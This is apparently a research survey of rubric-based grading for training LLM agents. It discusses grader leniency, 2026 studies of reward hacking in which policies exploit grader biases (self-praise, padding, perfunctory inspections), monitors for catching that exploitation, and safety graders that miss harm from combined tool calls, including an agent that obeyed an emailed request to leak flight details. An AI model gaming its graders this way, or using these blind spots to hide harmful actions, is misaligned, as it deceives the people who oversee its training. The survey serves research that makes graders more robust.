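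A lenient grader can score a worse run above a better one if its false passes fall unevenly between them. Suppose one run fails two items and another fails one, and the grader wrongly passes each failure 30.4% of the time, independently. The correct order then survives in about 61% of cases, the runs tie in 32%, and the worse run ranks higher in 6%. Gandhi and colleagues consider leniency the less harmful error because, they argue, a false pass narrows the differences between runs instead of reordering them. That would be true if the grader were equally lenient towards every run.

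The agent's model was worse at writing rubrics than at applying them. It reproduced only 21% of GPT-5.4's criteria for a run, while GPT-5.4's criteria for two different runs of the same task overlapped by 43%. When it merged the proposals for a group, it kept 15.3 criteria on average, compared with GPT-5.4's 6.3. A criterion with no failures in the group cannot separate one run from another, and only 31.3% of the criteria it kept had at least one failure, compared with 46.5% for GPT-5.4.

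### Three passes instead of one

To counter the leniency, Gandhi and colleagues had the agent's model score each run three times and counted an item as passed only if all three calls passed it. They also let the model reason before answering. If errors on the three calls were independent, the rates from the replay would change as follows:

false passes: 0.304³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

false fails: 1 − (1 − 0.013)³ = 0.038, or 3.8%

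If the errors were independent, the rule would remove about nine tenths of the false passes and triple the false fails. They are unlikely to be independent, because the same model grades the same run on the same item each time. If it mistakes the scanned contract for an installer once, it may well do so again.

Suppose the grader always passes a fifth of the failed items because it misreads something, and passes each of the others 13% of the time. Its false-pass rate on a single call is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.13, or 30.4%, the same as before. With three calls, the rate falls only to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.13³, or about 20%.

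How much the calls vary also depends on the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which graders repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0, but as little as 70% of the time at a temperature of 1. If three calls return nearly identical answers, the second and third add little information. Rewording the item between calls or using graders from different developers might make the errors less alike.

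The replay used single calls without reasoning, so it does not measure how well the three-call rule worked. The table shows the percentage of AppWorld tasks that the trained agents completed, which is indirect evidence of how well the rule worked.

| Grader used in training | Ordinary, one attempt | Ordinary, all three | Challenge, one attempt | Challenge, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3 | 72.8 | 61.5 | 43.9 |
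| Agent's model, reasoning and three calls | 81.1 | 65.5 | 61.0 | 36.9 |
| Agent's model, one call without reasoning | 79.3 | 60.9 | 54.3 | 36.7 |

The stricter version did better on all four measures, although on the challenge tasks it hardly changed how often the agent succeeded three times in a row. The researchers changed the reasoning and the number of calls together, so either could explain the gain.

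Self-grading cost about 3 cents per run, even with three scoring calls, compared with about 17 cents for grading with GPT-5.4. For task success, some developers may accept a loss of four points on ordinary tasks for that saving. The trade-off is harder to justify for an item that protects files, because the replay suggests that a self-grader mostly errs by overlooking failures.

### Consistent graders can still be wrong

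The replay used GPT-5.4's verdicts as the reference, so its results measure agreement with GPT-5.4, not correctness. Some of the 4,817 lenient verdicts may have been right. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 21 models that Norman and colleagues tested. On JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness, it chose the right answer 81.2% of the time and ranked ninth by kappa. That result is a reason not to treat its verdicts as the truth, although choosing between two answers differs from checking an item against a run.

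A grader that gives the same verdict on repeated tests can still be biased. Norman and colleagues found two models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that almost always repeated their verdicts, with a reliability above 0.95, but were strongly biased by the order of the answers. Each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased grader would choose the first answer 50% of the time. Qwen 3 8B's rate differed from 50% by 19 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 12.5 points.

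A grader that checks one run against a checklist cannot favour one answer over another, but it can still be consistently wrong. For example, a grader that always accepts "Shall I go ahead?" as sufficient confirmation before a deletion would have perfect repeat reliability but misgrade every deletion confirmed that way. Averaging or repeated calls would not correct the error, and a policy could learn to exploit it.

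A grader that does well in one setting may do poorly in another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 models on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that researchers should assess a grader's validity and reliability in the context where they use it. For tool calls, that means testing the grader on runs and items like those in training.

Human labels are one way to measure a grader's correctness, but Gandhi and colleagues did not collect any for DRACO's items, and they acknowledge that a consistent grader can still be systematically wrong. For some items, planting failures is a way to check the grader with less work. A developer could take runs in which the agent deletes only installers, edit one delete call and its response so that the agent deletes the contract, and count how often the grader still passes the item. The unedited runs would show how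 often it raises a false alarm. With 200 edited runs and a true miss rate of 30%, the estimate would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a grader like DRACO's self-grader from one that misses only a few per cent of failures.

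## Trained policies that satisfy the rubric and get worse

A grader's error rate measured before training can understate how often it will err during training, because training reinforces whatever the grader wrongly passes. A more accurate grader helps with this, but even a faultless one isn't enough if the rubric omits something important.

In the Downloads example, the first failure is a grader that accepts "Shall I go ahead?" when the item requires the agent to name every file. The second is a rubric with no item to protect the scanned contract.

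Several studies measured these failures in 2026. All graded written answers, mostly to medical and scientific questions, so they are evidence about answer quality, not about harmful tool calls.

### Grader errors that training seeks out

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. For each subject, they trained one policy with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three reference models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the answers against the same rubric items. Their verdicts were not used in the reward, so they could show where the training grader had given credit by mistake.

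Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the items that the training grader had newly passed and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly passed items that all three reference models reject / weight of all newly passed items

| Training grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

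With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, about two thirds of the new credit was false by the end of medical training. On the untrained model's medical answers, only 10.3% of the grader's verdicts were false passes.

Some of this rise may come from chance rather than from exploitation that looks deliberate. An item can count as newly passed because the answer happened to change, and once real improvements run out, a larger share of these changes will be errors. But the answers did get worse. The policy's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger grader finished at 31.6%.

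Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36.0% of cases, the grader credited an item with several requirements when the answer met only some of them. In 34.6%, it inferred something the answer didn't say, and in 29.4% it accepted a related topic or concept in place of the exact claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions.

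With the weak grader, the training reward gave no warning, because it kept rising until about the end of training. The researchers found a warning sign that needs no grader. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would be to write the same answers without seeing the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

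The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to do what the rubric requires without being prompted. In all four training runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the reference models' scores and peaked within 100 steps of when they did.

### Planting a bias to see when a policy finds it

A real grader has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one bias at a time. In their environment, CHERRL, one grader scores the answer against the rubric and another looks for an irrelevant feature:

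reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if the answer contains the feature and 0 otherwise. The features were specific words, phrases of blessing, a particular format and praise for the answer itself. CHERRL records the bonus and the rubric score separately, so the researchers could see when the reward rose but the rubric score did not.

They trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four biases on two datasets, and the policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. The table shows the step at which exploitation began, followed by an odds ratio. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones during the first 60 steps.

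| Planted preference | Instruction-following | Medical conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Specific words | step 116 (1.09) | step 91 (0.91) |
| Blessings | not exploited | step 68 (1.02) |
| Format | step 301 (0.86) | not exploited |
| Self-praise | step 478 (0.53) | step 460 (0.57) |

Within each dataset, the policy found a bias sooner if the feature it rewarded already tended to appear in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers it appears in. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, and a fixed bonus for one feature is probably easier to exploit than a real grader's subtler biases.

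On HealthBench, the self-praising policy scored 36.1%, compared with 42.8% for the untrained model and 47.4% for a policy trained without the bonus. The policies that exploited words and blessings scored 44.4% and 43.2%, so they lost most of the benefit of training but still scored above the untrained model.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent to find where exploitation starts in training logs, without access to the separate rubric score. Its best version came within 16 steps of the start in five of the six runs and was 82 steps off in the other. Simpler monitors that examined one training step at a time missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. A self-praising answer can look normal on its own, and the pattern becomes obvious only by comparison with earlier answers.

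### Correct verdicts on an incomplete rubric

To study the second failure, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy trained with the stronger grader to the untrained model's answers on 500 prompts. The same three reference models judged the answers with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

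Those are the percentages in the paper's text. Its table of counts, which leaves out ties, gives 86.3% and 82.2% of 432 prompts. On 304 of these prompts, the judges preferred the trained policy with the rubric and the untrained model without it. The ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
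| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety of the advice | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to an imbalance between two kinds of rubric item. Presence items reward an answer for containing something, such as at least three symptoms, while absence items penalize a fault, such as an invented eligibility rule. In the medical rubrics, presence items had 90.2% of the weight and absence items 8.6%, with the rest unclassified.

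Training raised the share of presence items met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence items met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The effects on the total score were about

presence items: 0.902 × 14.9 = +13.4 points

absence items: 0.086 × (−2.0) = −0.2 points

Neglecting absence items therefore barely reduced the policy's reward. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. A longer answer is more likely to include what a presence item requires, but also more likely to include a false claim.

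This evidence is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. The judges without the rubric also had criteria. Their instructions included the qualities in the table and a rule to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The two evaluations therefore applied different standards, and the judges without the rubric penalized what the rubric encouraged. Still, factual errors make medical advice worse under any reasonable standard.

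### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) raised the low weight on absence items in the same medical rubrics and found little benefit, which suggests that the low weight is not the whole problem. They also added two general items to every rubric, one requiring each part of the answer to be necessary and the other requiring each claim to be correct. That hardly helped either, perhaps because each item produces only one verdict on the whole answer and counts for little among about 30 items.

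Their own reward, FORK, judges every sentence. Recall (R) is the usual weighted share of rubric items met. Precision (P) is the share of sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of the two:

F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

A higher β weights recall more heavily. With β = 1, an answer with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.2 scores 0.32, while one with 0.6 on both scores 0.60. Under the standard reward, the first answer would score 0.8 and the second 0.6.

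To decide which sentences are necessary, FORK divides one unit of credit for each rubric item equally among the sentences that address it. When several sentences repeat a point, each therefore gets less credit. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the grader sets for that answer.

The table gives results for medical answers, and all values except length are percentages. The win rate is how often GPT-5.4, without seeing the rubric, preferred the policy's answers to the untrained model's.

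| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Length relative to untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 1.0 |
| Standard rubric reward | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| More weight on absence items | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| Two general items added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4 | 1.5 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 1.5 |

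The paper's abstract reports a rise from 10.6% to 68.0%. The 10.6% is from a method that adds new rubric items during training, and the standard reward did worse.

FORK's advantage over a reward for overall preference is mostly better coverage. With different judging instructions, FORK's win rate was 84.8% on these prompts and 88.6% on HealthBench, compared with 80.8% and 89.4% for the preference reward. FORK had lower coverage on ResearchQA, a test of scientific questions, where a version with β = 1.25 met 58.9% of the rubric items, compared with 64.4% for the standard reward. That version's win rate was higher, at 67.1% compared with 16.1%.

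### Attacking a rubric before training

FORK leaves the rubric unchanged, whereas RubricArmor tries to find the missing items before training begins. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

In each round, one model writes a poor answer that passes every item, and another confirms that the answer has a serious defect. A third model revises the rubric until the answer fails at least one item, and a reviewer checks that the other valid items remain. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

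The researchers tested whether a rubric gave the better of two answers a higher score. Across nine test sets, RubricArmor's rubrics did so 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best alternative and 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt. When the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out bad answers, accuracy was only 71.7%. In one benchmark, the average rubric grew only slightly, from 4.36 to 4.66 items.

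Policies trained with the repaired rubrics scored best in 13 of 15 comparisons, often by a small margin. They kept their lead when the evaluation adjusted for length and formatting, which the researchers call indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking. The method depends on models to recognise the defects, so the rubric won't cover a fault that they all overlook.

### Training on a random part of the rubric

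A third remedy makes individual shortcuts less reliable ways to earn reward. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of the rubric items from the reward at each training step. It removes the same items for all attempts at the same prompt, so GRPO can still compare those attempts. A variant called Block Dropout removes items with similar wording together, because a remaining paraphrase could keep rewarding the same shortcut.

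They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to evaluate the trained model on questions from other datasets. The table shows the scores Claude gave, in percent.

| Test | Items removed | Best score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | none | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | about half | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA | none | 67.5 | 50.4 |
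| ResearchQA | about half | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On ResearchQA, the score had fallen 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping training near the peak, around step 200, would have preserved more of the score than dropout did, but a developer would need a trustworthy evaluation to know when to stop. With about 60% of the rubric items removed, the average on HealthBench-Hard was 27.7%, slightly worse than with the full rubric.

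Nearly all the results come from single training runs, and one of the few repeats did not reproduce the original gain. On the medical task, removing half the items raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average from 23.2% to 26.2%, the largest medical gain in the study. A second run with the same settings scored 23.1%.

### The same failures in tool calls

These experiments did not test tool calls, so their implications for agents are inferred. Suppose an item reads "inspects the folder before deleting". An agent can meet it by listing the folder, ignoring the response and deleting everything. The grader correctly marks the item as met, but the contract is still deleted. A policy might learn this shortcut early in training because most careful runs also list the folder. In this respect, listing the folder resembles the features that CHERRL's policies exploited first.

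A grader might even credit an inspection that never happened. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes an item that required a medical answer to ask where the patient lived. The grader passed an answer that only mentioned that guidelines differ between regions. Fan and Yoon also took 1,000 answers that graders had credited, removed the content that an item required, and graded the answers again. GPT-4o-mini still passed the item in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%.

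Code can check the tool-call log for an inspection, but it is harder to establish whether the agent used the result. A stricter rubric item could require that each deleted file was identified as an installer in an earlier tool response.

An item such as "makes no unauthorised call" has the opposite weakness, because an agent can meet it by doing nothing. In an invented example, a rubric has three presence items: the agent lists the folder before deleting, removes the installers, and reports what it deleted. Two absence items forbid deleting other files and making calls outside the folder. A perfunctory agent lists the folder, deletes everything in it and reports the deletions. A careful agent deletes only the installers but forgets the report, and an idle agent makes no calls.

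| Weight on absence items | Perfunctory | Careful | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

With weights like those in the medical rubrics, the agent that destroyed the contract scores highest. At the other extreme, the careful agent scores barely higher than the idle one. If it had a 15% chance of failing one absence item, through its own mistake or the grader's, its expected reward would be no higher than the reward for doing nothing.

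A version of FORK for tool calls would give the idle agent no reward, since it meets no presence items. But it would treat a destructive call much like an unnecessary sentence. An agent that met every presence item in ten calls, one of which deleted the contract, would have a precision of 0.9 and a reward of about 0.95, so a veto would still be necessary. Dividing credit among calls could also discourage caution, because five calls to open unclear files would share the credit for one inspection item.

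In many training steps, dropout would remove the rubric item that protects the contract, unless the developer exempted that item. *Rubric Dropout* mentions such exemptions as a possible extension but does not test them.

RubricArmor's approach may transfer more easily. An attacking agent could use a simulated folder to search for runs that pass every item but still lose a file, such as the perfunctory run. However, the search could find only the kinds of damage the simulation can represent.

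Some evidence suggests that these concerns apply to agents. Wang and colleagues cite *Chaining the Evidence*, a paper on search agents, among those reporting that rubric-trained systems exploited their graders. RUBAS penalizes empty reasoning because its designers expected a policy to use it as a shortcut.

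## Recorded runs in which harm appears only in combination

Suppose an agent helps a user arrange business trips. It is allowed to read the user's private itinerary to get the dates, and to email people outside the company, for instance to send a supplier an agenda. If it reads the itinerary and then emails the details to the supplier, the two permitted calls together cause harm by disclosing where the user will be.

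In one published run that closely follows this pattern, a user asked an agent to read the latest email from a research partner. The email contained a request to send a third person a summary of the user's future flights, and the agent looked up the flights and sent the summary. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists this run among the mistakes of its safety grader, which read the whole run and judged it safe.

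When a run's tool calls are harmful only in combination, a reward that adds up verdicts on single calls can't penalise the run without also penalising harmless ones. Graders given the whole run, or the files and messages it leaves behind, can in principle detect the harm, but in tests on recorded runs they missed much of it.

### Why isolated scores don't add up

Let s(read) and s(email) be a grader's scores for the two calls when it sees each one without the other. The run's reward is their sum. A run that only reads the itinerary is harmless, so it should get no penalty, and neither should a run that only emails the supplier. This means that

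s(read) = 0 and s(email) = 0, so s(read) + s(email) = 0

The run that makes both calls is therefore not penalized either. To give it −1, the grader would have to lower the score of at least one call to −0.5 or below, and a harmless run that made only that call would get the same low score.

The problem gets worse as the combination gets longer. Suppose ten purchases together exceed the user's budget, but any nine stay within it. If the ten scores add up to −1, the total after leaving out one purchase averages −0.9 across the ten possible omissions, so at least one harmless run of nine purchases must score −0.9 or lower, almost the full penalty.

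Changing the weights doesn't help, because any weight multiplied by 0 is still 0. A veto doesn't help either, because it applies only when a call fails, and both calls pass. In a GRPO group with one run that only reads, one that only emails and two that do both, all four rewards are equal, so the agent learns nothing from the group. If the rubric also rewards informative emails, training will favour the disclosure.

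A call's arguments sometimes contain evidence of the harm. A grader that sees only the email can read the flight numbers in it, though it can't tell whether they came from the private itinerary or the user supplied them for the email. The calls that delete two copies of the scanned contract, one in Downloads and one in the backup folder, contain no such evidence. Each contains only a path, and each deletion is harmless while the other copy exists.

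Fixed rules, like language models, can miss harm that appears only in combination if they check calls one at a time. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) uses such rules to detect forbidden calls and acknowledges that a sequence of harmless-looking calls can be harmful.

### What changes when the grader sees the earlier steps

A grader that knows the history can score a call by how much harm it adds. Let V be 0 while no harm has occurred and −1 once it has. The score for step t is then

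V after step t − V before step t

When these scores are summed over a run, each intermediate value of V is added once and subtracted once, so the total is the last value minus the first. That total is −1 for a run that ends in harm and 0 for one that doesn't.

Reading the itinerary leaves V at 0, so that call scores 0. Emailing it lowers V to −1, so the email scores −1. The penalty falls on the email because the harm was still avoidable until then. If the agent instead emails the agenda before reading the itinerary, nobody learns anything private and both calls score 0. Scoring each call in isolation would give the same total in either order.

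In the contract example, the second deletion gets the penalty, whichever copy the agent deletes first. Because the agent also reads its history before it acts, it can learn from this penalty that deleting a file is acceptable while another copy remains but not once that copy is gone. Training on scores given to each call in isolation would give it no reason to make this distinction.

The agent may have gone wrong before the last call. For example, it might share an empty folder with the supplier and later, at the user's request, move the itinerary into that folder. Moving the file completes the disclosure, but sharing the folder may have been the mistake. The training rule can also penalize earlier calls. With ARCO's reward-to-go, for example, an earlier call's return includes the −1 from the later one.

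When Tian and colleagues hid the history from ARCO's rubric model, the agents lost at most 1.8 points, with the largest loss on MuSiQue, which allowed the most searches. This is weak evidence about combined harm, because a search query is fairly easy to judge from its own words and the question, and no pair of searches in ARCO's environment could injure anyone. A grader without the history can therefore recognise useful searches nearly as well and still be unable to recognise that a second deletion is harmful in combination with the first.

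### Whether preparation counts as harm

Anyone who labels single steps for training must decide how to label a step that made harm possible. In *Agent MechSuits*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that creates an empty script. Creating the script is harmless unless a later step fills it with something destructive, and then the first step becomes part of the harm.

One paper labels the steps of command-line agents on 194 tasks, about half of them malicious, to train a detector that reads the agent's internal states. In the malicious tasks, a step is labelled harmful only if it directly carries out the attack. The detector trains on those steps and the agent's refusals, but not on the preparatory steps in between. A separate test of early warning uses the step just before each harmful one and counts that preparatory step as harmful.

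The detector reached an accuracy of up to 96.77% on the early-warning test, a result Luo and colleagues call preliminary. By their description, the test contains no harmless steps, so a detector that flagged every step would score 100%.

The choice of label would matter a great deal if it were used as a reward. Suppose an agent reads the itinerary in 100 runs and then discloses it by email in two. If a labeller marks the read as −1 in those two runs and 0 in the other 98, reading averages −0.02, which is a fair estimate of its risk. If the labelled data contain only the reads that came before a disclosure, the average is −1, and the agent would learn not to read the itinerary. Penalising the email and leaving the read at 0 avoids this problem, as long as the grader is shown the read.

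### Reading the run or checking what it changed

A grader can look for harm in the record of the agent's calls and messages, or in the files, accounts and settings the agent left behind. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compared the two approaches. The run-reading grader received the task, the tool calls and the agent's final message. The state-checking grader received none of the run but could inspect the environment with read-only tools. Both graders used the same kind of model and the same definition of harm.

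The runs came from simulated file-system tasks, simulated web-browser tasks, and OS-Harm, a collection of computer-use runs that people had labelled as safe or unsafe. The table shows how many of the 127 harms each grader caught. In the last column, a single grader had both the run and the inspection tools.

| Source | Harms | Run-reading | State-checking | Either of the two | One grader with both |
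|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 44 | 68% | 89% | 93% | 91% |
| Browser | 22 | 23% | 95% | 95% | 91% |
| OS-Harm | 61 | 67% | 64% | 77% | 69% |
| All | 127 | 60% | 78% | 86% | 80% |

The percentages show the two places where evidence of harm can be found, and a reward that accounts for combined harm has to draw on both. They don't measure how well either grader detects combined harm, because Setia and colleagues didn't use combination as a criterion when choosing these harms.

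The state-checker alone caught 33 harms. In many of these, the run looked routine because the agent had only changed a destination. In one, the agent saved a decoy payment card instead of the user's, and the record showed only that it had saved a card. The browser figure is low for a similar reason, since a mouse click, unlike most shell commands, doesn't show what action it performs.

Setia and colleagues give an invented example that resembles the itinerary. An agent emails a slide deck to a group, as the user asked, but the group includes an address outside the company. A grader could read every step without finding the disclosure, because the outside address appears only in the group's membership list.

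The run-reader alone caught ten harms. Eight were OS-Harm runs in which the agent had complied with a harmful instruction but left the environment unchanged. One of the other two may be a labelling error, because the damage appears to have been there before the agent started.

Both graders missed the remaining 18 harms. One was a deletion, and the state-checker couldn't distinguish the deleted file from one that had never existed. It would have the same trouble with the contract, because a Downloads folder without it looks normal to a grader with no record that it was there. In another case, the harmful effect had not yet appeared when the state-checker ran.

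Giving one grader both kinds of evidence worked less well than combining two separate verdicts, although the difference was only one episode on the file system tasks and one on the browser tasks. The grader with both kinds of evidence also checked less, averaging 12.6 tool calls per run on the 150 OS-Harm runs, compared with 24.1 for the state-checker. In one browser run, the state-checker found the harm, but the grader with both kinds of evidence declared the run harmless after reading the agent's record.

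The wording of a request may also sway a run-reader. In 52% of its misses on the file system and browser tasks, its explanation included that the agent had followed instructions, and in 35% that the operation was routine. These reasons almost never appeared when it caught a harm. Setia and colleagues then varied the wording around two harmful tasks while keeping the agent's harmful command and its result identical. When they added a statement that the work was authorised, the run-reader caught one of six harms, down from four of six. That difference could be due to chance. The state-checker caught all six harms under every wording.

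Catching more harm brought more false alarms. Of 86 harmless OS-Harm runs, the run-reader flagged 6, the state-checker flagged 14, and at least one of the two flagged 15. People had labelled OS-Harm from the record of each run, so a few of the state-checker's false alarms might be real harms that the labellers couldn't see. There were no false alarms on the other two sources, but the state-checker gave no verdict on 26 of 75 browser runs, all of them harmless. The study also has only one attempt per task variant and no repeated verdicts.

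### Reading the whole run is not enough

Hong and colleagues ran a more direct test, giving graders examples picked from LongSafety, a benchmark of long texts, in which no single passage is unsafe but the combination is. In one example, the passages contain exaggerated claims for a product, misleading advertising and a plan to reach consumers. The table gives the share of unsafe examples that each grader caught. For comparison, the middle column covers examples with a few clearly unsafe passages in a long, otherwise harmless text.

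| Grader, all based on Qwen3-8B | A few unsafe passages | Unsafe only in combination |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 28.2% | 20.7% |
| Fine-tuned model | 44.8% | 34.8% |
| AgentAuditor, which consults safety guidelines | 39.1% | 27.5% |
| MAGE, which keeps a running written memory | 50.2% | 33.2% |
| TRACE | 61.3% | 60.6% |

TRACE uses one model to compress the whole run into 16 vectors, then gives a second model both the run and the vectors to judge. It was the only grader that detected harmful combinations about as well as single unsafe passages, though it still missed about four in ten combinations. The passages were paragraphs of text, not tool calls. The vectors are unreadable, so a developer who used TRACE as a reward could not look up which calls it had connected.

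TRACE's errors on agents' runs suggest why the itinerary case is hard. In another run that it wrongly passed, a user asked the agent to send a certain doctor the details of all patients with Huntington's disease. The agent searched the patient records, looked up doctors with that name and emailed the list without checking whether the doctor was entitled to it. Hong and colleagues observe that a search followed by an email looks like ordinary office work. They conclude that to catch many of the missed cases, a grader must track where information came from, where it went and who had permission to see it.

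The usual tests of whole-run graders don't isolate the ability to detect harm that appears only in combination. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 synthetic runs, 497 of them unsafe, with an average of nine turns. In some runs, a risk appears early and takes effect several turns later, including cases where a harmless-looking action becomes dangerous because of what follows. People checked every label, but the labels apply to whole runs, not individual steps, and the main results don't separate combined harm from other kinds. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) extends the same whole-run format to two other agents.

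GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 score on ATBench, at 76.7%. It caught 87.1% of the unsafe runs, but its published precision implies that it also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. This is partly because ATBench is designed to be difficult, with safe runs that often come from the same scenario as an unsafe one but have the risk removed or correctly handled. Qwen3Guard, the model family that supplied the guard baseline in *RUBAS*, caught 0.4% of the unsafe runs.

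Explaining the harm was harder than detecting it. GPT-5.4 identified the type of failure, from 14 categories, in only 13.5% of unsafe runs. A grader that can detect unsafe runs but not explain what went wrong may be usable as a reward for the whole run, but it would be a poor guide to which of two calls to penalize.

### Four remedies as rewards

A reward can account for combined harm in at least four ways. A rubric can include items about the whole run or forbid certain sequences of calls. A check can examine the final state of the environment. The training system can also record the private data the agent has read and compare each outgoing message with it.

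The invented example below shows the penalty from three of these, assuming each works as designed. The order rule forbids emailing outsiders after reading the itinerary. The end-state check tests whether the user's sent mail contains itinerary details and whether at least one copy of the contract survives.

| What the agent does | Isolated scores | Order rule | End-state check | Record of private data |
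|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the itinerary, then emails the agenda | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads the itinerary, then emails it | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Does the same, then empties the sent-mail folder | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Deletes the contract and its backup | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

#### Items about the whole run

With an item such as "no private detail reaches anyone outside the company", the grader could judge the first three rows correctly, and a second item about surviving copies could cover the fourth. This is the most flexible remedy and needs no new software. The grader has to read the whole run, but only once, after it ends.

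The grader can't detect harm that depends on information missing from the record, such as the outside address in an internal mailing list. It may also fail to connect two calls that are far apart, as TRACE did. A rubric item that names the source and the destination might help by specifying what to look for, though neither Hong and colleagues nor Setia and colleagues tested such rubrics. Basic GRPO also applies a penalty for the whole run equally to every call in it, including the harmless read.

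#### Forbidden orders of calls

Code can check the order of calls in a log with very little compute, and it gives the same answer every time. The rules are hard to write, though, because the 805 tools in *RUBAS* can form about 647,000 ordered pairs, before counting combinations of three or more. A developer could instead label each tool by whether it reads private data or sends data out, then forbid sending data out after private data has been read. With 40 tools that read and 20 that send, this takes 60 labels instead of 800 separate rules.

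Such a rule penalises the agent for sending a harmless agenda after reading the itinerary, as in the first row. An agent trained on it might stop emailing people or avoid reading things it needs. The rule also misses harm that doesn't depend on order, such as the two deletions. Catching that would require a rule against making both calls.

#### Checks of the end state

A check of the final state can detect the lost contract no matter which calls the agent used to delete it, but a check written in advance may be too narrow. The fixed checks supplied with the file system tasks caught only 8 of the 44 harms. Setia and colleagues had deliberately varied how the agent caused each harm, so this figure shows how brittle such checks are rather than how they usually perform. In eight runs that varied only the destination folder, the fixed checks caught no harm, the run-reader caught four and the state-checker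 caught all eight. Comparing the whole environment before and after the run would be less brittle, and the earlier snapshot would also reveal that a file had disappeared.

A model that inspects the environment is more flexible but slow. On OS-Harm, the state-checker took about two and a half minutes per run and cost 3.6 cents with a DeepSeek model, or 51 cents with GPT-4.1. At those rates, checking the 56,000 runs used to train *RUBAS* would cost about $2,000 or $28,000 and take about 2,300 hours, or less with several graders working in parallel.

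End-state checks also need an environment with a real state. In CM2's training, a language model made up most of the tools' responses, so an end-state check would have had no folder to inspect. Even in a real environment, the check misses harm that leaves no trace or whose traces the agent has removed. The developer also has to decide what reward to give a run when the check returns no verdict, as happened in a third of the browser runs.

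#### A running record of private data

The fourth remedy gives a call-by-call grader the part of the history it needs. When the agent reads the itinerary, the system adds the itinerary to a list of private data. When the agent sends an email, the grader checks the message and the recipient against that list. The grader then penalizes the email and lets the agenda through.

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes systems that could supply such a record. Fides labels data by how confidential and trustworthy it is, and Agent-Sentry builds graphs of how an agent's actions depend on one another. Researchers can test a record by planting recognisable dummy data and watching where it turns up. According to *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026), the MCPHunt benchmark does this with credentials that move between tool servers.

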